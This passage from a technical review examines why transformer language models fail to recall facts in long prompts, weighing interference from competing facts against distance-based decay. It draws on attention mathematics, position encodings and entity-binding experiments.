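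Whatever its cause, the initial rise means that the effect of adding filler depends on how much is already there. Testing only zero to ten repetitions would have suggested that distance improves recall. The prompts with distracting facts avoid this range because they always have ten repetitions immediately before the question.

More information about a person can also improve recall. In a list of 19 possessions, Janik expanded the fifth, tenth and fifteenth facts. Janik expanded "Paul has a guitar", for example, by adding that the guitar was electric and that Paul played it in a local garage band. GPT-J then recalled the expanded facts better, even though Janik still asked only what Paul had.

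This seems to conflict with the harm done by adding occupations, since both changes tell the model more about Paul. But the expanded sentence is about the guitar and refers to Paul as "he", so it adds no second statement that begins with Paul's name and leads to a different noun. It may also give the model more places to find the answer, because the vectors for "plays" and "garage band" come later in the sentence and may carry some information about Paul and the guitar. Janik suggests that the additions made the facts more salient, but did not compare them with additions of equal length unrelated to the object.

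People also remember material better when they elaborate on it. *Drawing on Memory* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that keep notes between sessions. An agent recalls a fact better when it stores the fact as a concrete scene and reconstructs that scene before answering.

The occupation result fits poorly with Radvansky and Zacks's situation account, if that account applies to language models at all. If GPT-J combined Paul's job and his guitar into one representation of him, doing so did not protect its recall of the guitar.

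Repeating the whole list of facts also improved recall, and shuffling the order the second time improved it slightly more. Repetition helped more when ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty" separated the two lists, much as people remember more when they space out their study. However, Janik put the filler either between the two lists or after the second one, so spacing the lists apart also brought the second list closer to the question. That could explain some of the benefit.

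### Janik's explanation

Janik considers two reasons why a language model might remember like a person. The transformer's design might resemble human memory in some way. Or people may write in ways that suit their own memories, and a model trained on their texts may learn the pattern. Janik thinks the second reason accounts for most of the results.

Position encoding could directly produce the recall advantage of the last facts in a list, because in Janik's account the match between two positions weakens as they get further apart. But the smallest Pythia model, which has about a hundredth of GPT-J's parameters, uses the same kind of encoding and showed no such advantage. The initial rise in recall also goes against a built-in preference for nearby text.

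Janik makes an exception for interference, which might come from the architecture itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Attention finds information by similarity.
2. Two facts about Paul both match a question about Paul.
3. Attention may select both, which makes it harder to recall the one the question asks for.
4. This kind of forgetting may therefore come from the transformer's design.

Janik offers this as a conjecture, writing that both facts "could be easily picked out during the matching procedure". The experiments measured only whether the answers were correct, and Janik did not measure attention or analyse the wrong answers.

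Attention works by similarity, as its formula shows, but it is uncertain which similarity matters here. A model could learn queries that match Paul and possession together, and "Paul is a physicist" would then be a poor match for "Paul has a". An experimenter could test this by changing the name, the relation or both in a distracting fact and measuring how its attention score changes in the heads that retrieve the answer.

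If sharing a name makes a fact match the question, "Paul is a physicist" should also get more attention than "Mark is a physicist" in the same position. If this attention is what harms recall, the guitar's share of attention should fall, and fall further on trials the model gets wrong.

A correlation of this kind would not prove that attention to the occupation caused the errors. The experimenter could test this by blocking that attention and checking whether recall recovers. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used this method on questions such as which box contains the medicine. Blocking attention in six middle layers from the last position to the word "medicine" in the question lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%, so the model evidently relied on information that passed through that word.

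However, blocking attention can miss indirect effects. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put irrelevant sentences before a factual question, which lowered the score that models gave the right answer. Blocking the middle-layer attention heads from attending to the irrelevant text at the last position raised the score by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with the outputs from a prompt without the irrelevant text recovered 41 to 90% of the loss. The irrelevant text must therefore have affected the heads indirectly as well. So even if blocking attention to Paul's occupation failed to restore recall, the occupation could still be responsible.

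The wrong answers would be easier to collect. "Physicist" would suggest that the model had retrieved the other fact about Paul, and someone else's piano would suggest that it had confused two people. An object from outside the list would be consistent with the model continuing the list.

Even if all these tests succeeded, they would not show that the architecture alone is responsible. Training determines the matrices that produce queries and keys, and therefore what counts as similar. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* included a transformer with random weights and concluded that the ability to recall words exactly is learned. The architecture allows Paul's two facts to compete, but a trained model might learn to avoid this. Janik notes that a model of similar ability with a different architecture would allow a better comparison, but none was available in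 2023.

### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the comparison between the same people and other people on a newer model. Later experiments mostly use other kinds of distracting text. Wang and Sun repeatedly updated a set of keys, giving each key rival values, while *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* added facts about a second subject. Kukreja and colleagues describe a "now-standard" division of context into five classes: text that gives the answer, text that gives a false answer, the same relation for another subject, an unrelated statement, and random tokens. None of these classes covers a different fact about the same subject.

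Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, came close to varying only the name. They hid one relevant record among 300, in prompts of about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated. When the other records had the same format but described different subjects, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. When the other subjects had the same surname as the target, accuracy was 100% for Claude and 98.3% for GPT-4.1. Sharing only a surname, rather than the whole name as in Janik's experiment, had little effect on accuracy, perhaps because the first names still distinguished the subjects.

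Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, did repeat whole names in a version of Anderson's fan experiment. GPT-4.1 read 32 sentences that put people in places, then judged whether given pairs had appeared. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and place occurred once to 91.5% when each occurred twice. A larger experiment with invented objects and places raised the fan from 1 to 20. The model recognised 97.0% of the pairs it had read at the lowest fan and 98.8% at the highest, but the rate at which it wrongly accepted new combinations of familiar objects and places rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

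These tests measured recognition, because the question contained both halves of the pair. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024) also found fan effects in language models but left open whether models fail at recall in the same way. Janik's question tests recall, because it gives only the name and the model has to supply the guitar. A model that accepts too many false pairs might still complete "Paul has a" correctly.

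## Whether distance alone lowers recall

GPT-J's recall falls slowly as filler gets longer, as it would if facts decayed in a transformer, but longer filler changes several things at once. It moves the fact further from the question, adds tokens that each take a little attention, and may create distances longer than any in the model's training. Some models also have a mechanism designed to favour recent text.

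### Position encoding and unfamiliar distances

Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend partly on distance. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a kind of decay from this, in which a head becomes less able to give similar tokens more attention than random ones as distance grows. A setting called the base controls how slowly the slowest pairs of numbers rotate, and longer prompts need a higher base. A model whose base is too low can still predict ordinary text well but fail to retrieve facts from far back in the prompt.

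Distance can even reverse a preference, as Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, explain. Suppose that the query is "country" and the two keys are "France" and "chair". If both keys are $m$ tokens away from the query, the head's preference for France is

$$D(m) = S_{\text{France}}(m) - S_{\text{chair}}(m)$$

where $S$ is the attention score. A head that prefers France at distance zero may still have a negative $D(m)$ at some other distance, where it favours the chair. Over 32,768 tokens, with settings like those of Llama 3, the fastest pair of numbers turns more than 5,000 times and the slowest about a hundredth of a turn. The fast pairs therefore add something close to random noise to the score as distance changes, and the slow pairs keep the preference steady. A head can't simply do without the fast pairs, because it needs them to tell neighbouring positions apart.

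Such a reversal would be decay in the strict sense, since nothing in the intervening text contributes to it. But recall would not fade steadily, and a fact could become easier to find again at a greater distance. Reversals also seem to matter more for reasoning than for recall. When Wu and colleagues examined 49 task settings, reversals were the main weakness in reasoning tasks, while retrieval tasks suffered mostly from heads that could not distinguish adjacent positions. Rescaling the fast pairs, with no further training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the encoding causes some errors in long prompts.

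Distances beyond the training range cause a different problem. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained small models on passages of 512 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With the original transformer's position encoding, predictions got worse once the text ran more than about 50 tokens over the training length. With rotary encoding, the models could handle about 200 extra tokens. The test measured prediction of ordinary text, not recall of facts, but a model that handles unfamiliar positions badly will probably do worse at both. Training on longer passages moves the limit, so the problem reflects the model's training more than its memory. A fair test of decay must therefore use lengths the model was trained to handle.

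### Is dilution decay or weak interference?

Softmax gives even irrelevant tokens some attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if the target's lead in score stays the same, its weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens. To keep its weight, the target needs a lead that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, as *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) also derives. If the prompt has ten times as many tokens, the lead must increase by about 2.3.

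*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in collections of up to a million tokens to this dilution. One remedy it studies multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so any number of them can be added without harm.

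Dilution works by interference, because other tokens compete with the target for attention, although it looks like decay in an experiment. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how strongly different texts compete, using the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve relevant text. The passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 higher than repeated filler sentences such as "The grass is green", but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic without the answer. On average, a token from a related passage received about 340 times as much attention as a token of filler.

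Filler therefore differs from a competing fact only in degree, and dilution is best understood as very weak interference, although it is convenient to group it with decay. Hiding the filler from the model should remove the loss in recall caused by dilution and leave any loss caused by position, so the two can be measured separately.

### Models that forget by design

Some designs build decay into attention. Press and colleagues proposed one called ALiBi, which replaces other position encodings with a penalty for distance:

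$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j)$$

Here $i$ is the position of the query, $j$ is the position of the key, and $m$ is a slope that differs from head to head. In a model with eight heads per layer, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. After softmax, the penalty multiplies a token's weight by $e^{-m(i-j)}$, relative to a token at the query's position. At a distance of 100 tokens, 68% of that weight remains in the head with the shallowest slope and almost none in the head with the steepest. At 1,000 tokens, only 2% remains even with the shallowest slope. This is decay because the text in between doesn't affect the penalty.

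Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, let the model choose how quickly to forget. For each token, each head computes a forget gate $f$ between 0 and 1, and the weight of an earlier token $j$ is multiplied by

$$F_{ij} = \prod_{l=j+1}^{i} f_l$$

before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. ALiBi is the special case in which every gate in a head has the same value, $e^{-m}$. When the gates depend on the text, a head can forget rapidly at one point and hardly at all at another, which is closer to the active forgetting that some neuroscientists propose than to passive fading.

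Lin and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter version of this model on texts of 16,384 tokens and hid a fact at various depths in long prompts. Despite its built-in decay, the model retrieved the fact almost perfectly up to the training length, while comparable standard transformers sometimes failed in the harder version of the test. Some of the model's heads attended only to nearby text, but others could attend to the whole prompt. Decay in some heads therefore does not necessarily reduce recall if other heads preserve the information.

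Evicting entries from the cache is another form of designed forgetting. It amounts to decay if the system always deletes the oldest entries. If the system deletes the entries that seem least useful, the content of the text affects which entries remain.

### Masked filler and whitespace

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether hiding the filler removes the harm. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B the information for a problem, then filler, then the question. The problems included school maths, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding up three of 50 variables whose values the prompt listed. In one condition, they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it, but still counted its positions, which kept the information as far from the question as with visible filler.

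With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell on every task, by 7.9 to 50 percentage points. Visible whitespace of the same length, placed between the information and the question, lowered accuracy by 7 to 48 points. When Du and colleagues put the whitespace first, so that the information came immediately before the question, accuracy still fell by 7 to 20 points. They concluded that length alone lowers accuracy, whatever the filler contains and wherever the information is.

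These losses are in solving problems, however, and the models could often still recall the information. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems word for word, as many as without filler, but its accuracy at answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Recital of the 50 variables fell from 100% to 83%, while accuracy at adding three of them fell from 96% to 11%.

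Du and colleagues also found that a model does better if it first copies out the relevant text and solves the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's maths score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model must therefore have been able to retrieve the necessary facts in many of the cases it had been getting wrong. The experiments are good evidence that long prompts can impair reasoning, but much weaker evidence on whether distance makes a model forget.

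### A test of recall alone

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, used a task that needs no reasoning. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the secret code of the river. The model only has to supply the number. Liu compared prompts of equal length with the target statement in the same place and one of three kinds of text around it:

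- neutral filler, which consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
- competing statements, which gave secret codes in the same wording for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51
- the neutral filler again, but masked

A short prompt with only the statement and the question served as the baseline. Liu tested five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters at up to 2,048 tokens, and some of them at greater lengths. The main measure was the loss

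$$\Delta = \ln \frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct number. A loss of 1 means that the probability has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

Neutral filler barely reduced recall. With it, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and its median loss never exceeded 0.006. Competing statements in the same positions cut its accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 with random numbers and 4.76 with competing statements, which means the competing statements made the correct answer more than 100 times less probable.

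The result with neutral filler is evidence against both position and dilution as causes, since visible filler should produce the effects of both. But the evidence at the longest distances comes only from that one model. Three others showed the same pattern only up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was an exception, with accuracy dropping to 0.91 and a loss of 0.57 at just 2,048 tokens of neutral filler. Small models can therefore differ in how much length alone affects their recall.

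### Why masking may be a poor control

On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, masking the random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, although the same numbers did not lower it when the model could attend to them. The target was equally far from the question in both cases, so distance cannot explain the difference.

Du and colleagues used masked filler to isolate the effect of length. Liu suggests that masking leaves a long gap in the prompt's positions, which never occurs in training. If Liu is right, the problem is the unfamiliar gap rather than the number of tokens it spans, and masked filler adds a difficulty that ordinary long prompts do not have. The size of the effect also depends on the model, and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 from masking.

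Liu repeated their masking test on multiple-choice questions and found a similar harm, with accuracy falling by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. A smaller comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Whitespace, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, did far more harm than ordinary text. Thousands of consecutive spaces are probably also rare in training data. But Liu did not test neutral text on these questions beyond 4,096 tokens, so the results don't rule out that length itself harms reasoning in longer prompts.

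### What the competing statements measured

Most of Liu's competing statements gave the code of something else, such as a mountain, and shared only the wording and relation of the target. But because Liu drew the nouns at random, some statements gave a different code for the river. Prompts of 2,048 tokens contained an average of 3.2 of these rival values, and prompts of 32,768 tokens contained an average of about 50.

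The rival values caused nearly all of the decline in recall. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without any rival values, and 0.25 to 0.52 in prompts with at least one. Liu also inserted up to five statements that never mentioned the river, and their number explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival value, so the study does not show how hundreds of statements about other things would affect recall. In Ghaffari and colleagues' test on much larger models, about 300 records in the same format lowered recall slightly.

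Rival values also make the question ambiguous, because Liu's prompts don't specify which code is correct. Even a model that recalled every statement perfectly would have to divide its probability among the codes. With $n$ rivals, its average loss would be at least $\ln(n+1)$, or 0.69 for one rival and 1.79 for five. Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss was 1.37 with one rival and 3.26 with five. About half of that loss would occur without any forgetting, and the rest could arise if the model favours statements in certain positions, such as the most recent. The low accuracy with competing statements is therefore weak evidence about memory. This ambiguity does not affect Liu's evidence that neutral filler does no harm.

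### Attention share as a predictor

Liu also measured attention to the target. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the target in the short prompt, then recorded the average share of their attention that went to it in the other prompts. Across models, that share was 0.51 to 0.77 in the short prompts and 0.17 to 0.31 when the prompt included competing statements.

Over 126,473 trials with up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of the attention share explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss, compared with 2 to 8% for the logarithm of the prompt's length. The relationship between attention share and loss was nonlinear. Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss barely rose until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A model with such a threshold could give a moderate amount of attention to filler without any visible effect on its answers.

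This evidence is correlational, because Liu did not change the attention and measure the effect on recall. A rival value both takes attention from the target and makes the answer ambiguous, so loss could rise as attention share falls even if attention were not the cause. In prompts without rivals, where losses were small, attention share explained only 2 to 10% of the variance. The comparison with length is also somewhat uneven, because the prompts varied only fourfold in length while their content ranged from random numbers to direct contradictions. This limited how much length could explain. However, attention share also predicted loss much better than length did in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

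### Ordinary passages at a fixed length

Liu's sentences are artificial, but Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ordinary questions and passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer. The rest of the prompt consisted of repeated filler sentences, random passages, or passages that were on the same topic but lacked the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers on one set of questions, Natural Questions, with 200 questions in each condition:

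| Model | Repeated filler, 4,000 tokens | Repeated filler, 128,000 tokens | Random passages, 128,000 tokens | Related passages, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.0 | 55.5 | 30.5 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5 | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 77.5 |

The first two columns of numbers show the effect of length with the most neutral filler. The effect was large for the smallest model and negligible for the largest, which also stayed level on the three other sets of questions. Length alone can therefore reduce recall, but this seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than a necessary result of the transformer's design.

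The last three columns compare prompts of the same length. For the two weaker models, random passages lowered recall much more than repeated filler did, even though both were irrelevant to the question. This is hard to reconcile with decay, which should depend only on the amount of text, and supports the view that dilution is weak interference. A small number of related passages also caused most of the drop in recall. Replacing a tenth of the filler with related passages lowered Qwen2.5-7B's recall from 68.0% to 45.5%, and replacing the rest lowered it by only another 13 points.

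Length still mattered when related passages were present. Gao and colleagues started with prompts of 131,000 tokens, about a fifth of them from related passages, and removed only random passages. Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B improved although the amount of related text stayed the same. It improved about as much as when they removed related passages from prompts full of them, at least until fewer than 47,000 tokens remained. Diluted attention might explain this if the related passages had already pushed the target's share of attention close to a threshold like the one in Liu's study, where a little more dilution matters. But sharpening the softmax, which should have counteracted dilution, made Llama-3.1-8B worse. The model had not been trained with the sharper softmax, so this is not a clean test of the explanation.

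*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect of content in much shorter prompts. Two small models were given 20 excerpts of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time when it saw only that excerpt, and 24.5% when the other 19 were closely related to it. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less related ones raised the score to 30.5%. Most of the loss remained, perhaps because four closely related excerpts were still there, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the first few do the most harm. The same replacement raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 4.5 points, which could be chance, and made no difference when the excerpts were 80 words long.

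### Larger models and other tasks

Other experiments have lengthened prompts without adding much competition. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) asked models to process many items in one prompt and padded each item with noise. The padding more than doubled the length, but success rates stayed about the same for a given number of items. Kukreja and colleagues put 1 to 300 tokens of irrelevant text before a factual question. The harm to the right answer levelled off at about 50 tokens, but it should have kept growing if decay were the cause.

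Larger models mostly seem to tolerate neutral filler well. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved all of Du and colleagues' addition problems even with 30,000 tokens of whitespace inserted, though whitespace lowered some of their other scores. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on where in a long prompt a question appears. When the surrounding text was unrelated news and encyclopedia prose, position changed accuracy by at most 4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi k2.5 and MiMo-v2-Flash at up to 64,000 tokens, but a Qwen model lost about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

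In the same test, interference was severe when the surrounding text was other questions with worked solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points, though neutral text had not harmed it at 64,000 tokens. The models were evidently answering with material from elsewhere in the prompt. When the question was in the middle of the prompt, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding question, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

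Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, shortened prompts to as little as a quarter of their length by removing only irrelevant material. On BABILong, a test with facts scattered through long text, Claude Haiku and Sonnet improved by about 8 and 10 points. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 hardly changed, because they were already close to their best scores with the full prompt. Each cut both removed distracting text and shortened the prompt, so either change could explain the gains for Haiku and Sonnet.

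## How attention makes facts about one subject compete

Similar text harms recall more than distance does, and the softmax formula can explain why. Facts that match a question almost as well as the target does can draw more attention away from the target than thousands of unrelated words can. By the same formula, more facts about Paul should do almost no harm if the model can use the relation to distinguish them from the target.

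### A worked example

Suppose a prompt contains "Paul has a guitar" and ends with "Paul has a". As an illustration with invented scores, treat each fact as a single token in a single attention head. Let the guitar fact score 10 and each of 1,000 unrelated tokens score 0. Softmax gives an item with score $s$ a weight proportional to $e^s$, which is 22,026 for the guitar fact and 1 for each unrelated token. The guitar fact's attention share is 22,026 divided by 23,026, or 0.96. Adding more text lowers the share by very different amounts:

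| Text added | Score of each added item | Attention share of the guitar fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.96 |
| 9,000 more unrelated tokens | 0 | 0.69 |
| Nine compatible facts, relation matched loosely | 7 | 0.67 |
| Nine compatible facts, relation matched sharply | 3 | 0.95 |
| One rival value | 10 | 0.49 |
| Nine rival values | 10 | 0.10 |

A compatible fact that scores 7 takes as much attention as 1,097 unrelated tokens, so nine of them do slightly more damage than 9,000 unrelated tokens. At a score of 3, a compatible fact takes only as much as 20 unrelated tokens. In general, if the target scores $\Delta_j$ higher than item $j$, its share is

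$$\alpha_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

Suppose a score is the sum of one part for matching the subject and another for matching the relation. A compatible fact about Paul gets only the subject part, so the gap $\Delta_j$ between it and the target equals the relation part. If the subject part is 7 and the relation part is 3, the target scores 10 and compatible facts score 7. Swapping the two values lowers the compatible facts to 3, where they have little effect. A shared subject therefore harms recall only when the relation separates the facts poorly.

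However, relying on the relation raises the scores of other people's possessions. "Ann has a piano" would score 7 instead of 3, and nine such facts would lower the share to 0.67. A head can avoid both problems by making both parts large, or by responding strongly only when the subject and relation both match.

The example also limits Janik's explanation of GPT-J's errors. Each person in that experiment had only one extra fact, an occupation. One compatible fact that scores 7 lowers the share only from 0.96 to 0.91, while one that scores 9 lowers it to 0.71. If lost attention was the main reason GPT-J failed to recall the guitar, its heads must have scored "Paul is a physicist" almost as high as the right sentence when matching "Paul has a".

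A fact's share of attention differs from the probability that the model answers correctly. In the example with nine compatible facts at 7, the guitar fact still gets 20 times as much weight as any of the others. The others also favour different words, such as "physicist" and "Dublin", and many of these would not make sense after "Paul has a". A model could therefore lose a third of its attention to these facts and still answer correctly. A single rival value is more likely to cause a wrong answer, because it gets exactly as much weight as the guitar and is the right kind of word.

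### The same logarithm as in ACT-R

If $n$ facts match a question equally well and nothing else competes, each gets $1/n$ of the attention weight, and the logarithm of that share is $-\ln n$. ACT-R, the model of human memory that explains the fan effect, lowers the strength of a cue by the logarithm of its fan, the number of facts linked to it. Both penalties arise because more facts share a fixed total, which is attention weight in the transformer and activation in ACT-R.

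The match is exact only when the facts tie. In softmax, a competitor with gap $\Delta$ counts as $e^{-\Delta}$ of a fact, so an effective fan of $1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j}$ replaces $n$. Nine compatible facts with a gap of 3 raise it from 1 to 1.45, and nine with a gap of 7 raise it to only 1.01. ACT-R's standard equation counts every fact linked to the cue in full, whatever its relation. "Paul is a physicist" and "Paul has a piano" therefore add equally to Paul's fan in ACT-R, but in a transformer the piano should compete much more.

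In ACT-R, lower activation slows retrieval, but a transformer does the same amount of computation for each token however many facts compete. The logarithm also doesn't directly predict accuracy. Wang and Sun found that as rival values accumulated, accuracy fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of interference, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. With equal matches, the attention share halves each time the number of matches doubles, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line, but the share itself does not. Softmax makes some decline in accuracy likely, but its shape must also depend on how the model turns attention into an answer.

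### When scores vary

Real competitors do not all have the same score, and the more there are, the higher the best of them is likely to score. Ghaffari and colleagues derived a limit on accuracy from this. They assume that $N$ competitors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the target scores at most $\gamma$. They also assume that accuracy is no better than some base rate $a_0$ whenever the target's attention share is below a threshold $\rho$. Accuracy $A_N$ then satisfies

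$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,p^N, \qquad p = \Phi(b/\sigma), \qquad b = \gamma + \tau \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which divides all the scores before softmax.

The proof uses only the highest-scoring competitor. If any competitor scores above $b$, it takes enough attention on its own to push the target below the threshold. Each competitor stays below $b$ with probability $p$, so all $N$ stay below it with probability $p^N$. If the target's score is fixed, that probability tends to zero as $N$ grows, so to keep accuracy high, the target's score must grow at least as fast as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

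The expression grows slowly. With $\sigma = 1$, it is about 3.0 for 100 competitors, 3.7 for 1,000 and 4.3 for 10,000. It is only a minimum, because it ignores the combined weight of the other competitors. With 1,000 competitors at ordinary temperature, the target would need a score of about 7.4 to get half the attention.

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-4o with passages containing several rival values. The model answered all ten questions correctly when the passage had 100 sentences, and eight at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Accuracy did not fall further beyond 300 sentences, which suggests that passage length mattered less than the rival values, though ten questions per length are too few to tell.

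They also checked whether scores in real models are normally distributed and independent. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences and recorded how much attention each head of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B gave to each filler sentence. The logarithms of these amounts were not normally distributed. In both models, the logarithms passed a test of independence with 20 filler sentences but failed it with 100. Even so, the highest standardised value for Llama averaged 93 to 97% of the predicted $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. For Gemma, the prediction was close with 20 and 100 sentences but much too low with 50 (2.80, against a measured 4.18).

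Facts about one subject should violate the assumption of independence more seriously than filler does. They all contain the same name, so a head that responds to "Paul" raises all their scores together. Suppose each score is a shared part plus a part of its own. If $m$ is the average score of these facts and $r$ is the fraction of the variance that they share, the target's score has to reach roughly

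$$m + \sigma\sqrt{1-r}\,\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

when the shared part is at its average. The term that grows with $N$ is now smaller. If half the variance is shared, it falls from 3.0 to 2.1 for 100 facts. On the other hand, $m$ is well above the zero that the original bound assumes, and the target has to overcome it even when there are only a few facts. Applied to facts about Paul, the bound therefore probably exaggerates the harm from each further fact and underestimates the harm from the first few.

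### How models link a value to its subject

In a real prompt, "Paul" and "guitar" are separate tokens, and the model has to track which possession belongs to which person. Researchers call this binding. The link has to be in vectors at or after "guitar", because the model computes the vector at "Paul" before it reaches "guitar".

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use labels, which they called binding identifiers. A typical prompt placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for the city where one of them lived. In their account, the model marks Alice and France as belonging to one pair, and Bob and Thailand as belonging to another. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's label. The mark is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

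$$\text{vector for country } a \text{ in pair } k = f(a) + b(k)$$

People's names get a corresponding vector for the same pair.

If this is right, changing the label should change the answer even if the words stay the same. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two pairs' labels by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries inside LLaMA-30B. Accuracy fell from 99% to 0% on questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% on questions about the second. When they also swapped the people's labels, so that the labels matched again, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt also moved the vectors for the two people, and then for the two countries, to each other's positions in the prompt. This barely changed the answers, so the model was relying on the labels rather than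 the words' positions.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated where such labels come from. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". Swapping the labels nearly always switched the answer when the training data used a large vocabulary, but only 23% of the time when the vocabulary had five tokens. Varied data prevents a network from relying on fixed associations between words.

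A network with no attention also developed labels, and swapping them switched its answer every time. This weakens the argument that the transformer's architecture alone causes interference, since how a model marks facts as belonging together depends heavily on its training data. However, the network without attention received a fixed input of five tokens and never had to search a long prompt.

### Three ways to find the answer

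Later work found that simple labels for "first pair" and "second pair" do not suffice for long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports experiments on nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, that had to track up to 20 groups of words. A prompt might contain four short clauses, in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about what Tim loves. A *positional* mechanism retrieves the item from the fourth clause because Tim is in that clause. A *lexical* mechanism retrieves the item bound to the name "Tim". A *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer, obtained at an earlier step, to "tea" itself. The pointer is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?", because the vector at "Tim" cannot contain information about the later word "tea".

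Normally all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, the experimenters ran the model on another prompt, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last position, just before the model retrieved the answer, into the run on the original prompt. The new answer depends on what that vector refers to:

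| Mechanism | What the copied vector refers to | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie | Pie |

If the vector had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from clauses close to the right one, so the positional signal was imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and partly compensated. A formula that combined all three predicted the probabilities of the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula with position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability.

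The mechanism that takes over in the middle of the list depends on the question. If the answer comes last in its clause, as in "Tim loves tea", the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism. Janik's sentences, such as "Paul has a guitar", have this form. If GPT-J worked the same way, it would have relied on the person's name to recall facts in the middle of the list, and a compatible fact shares that name.

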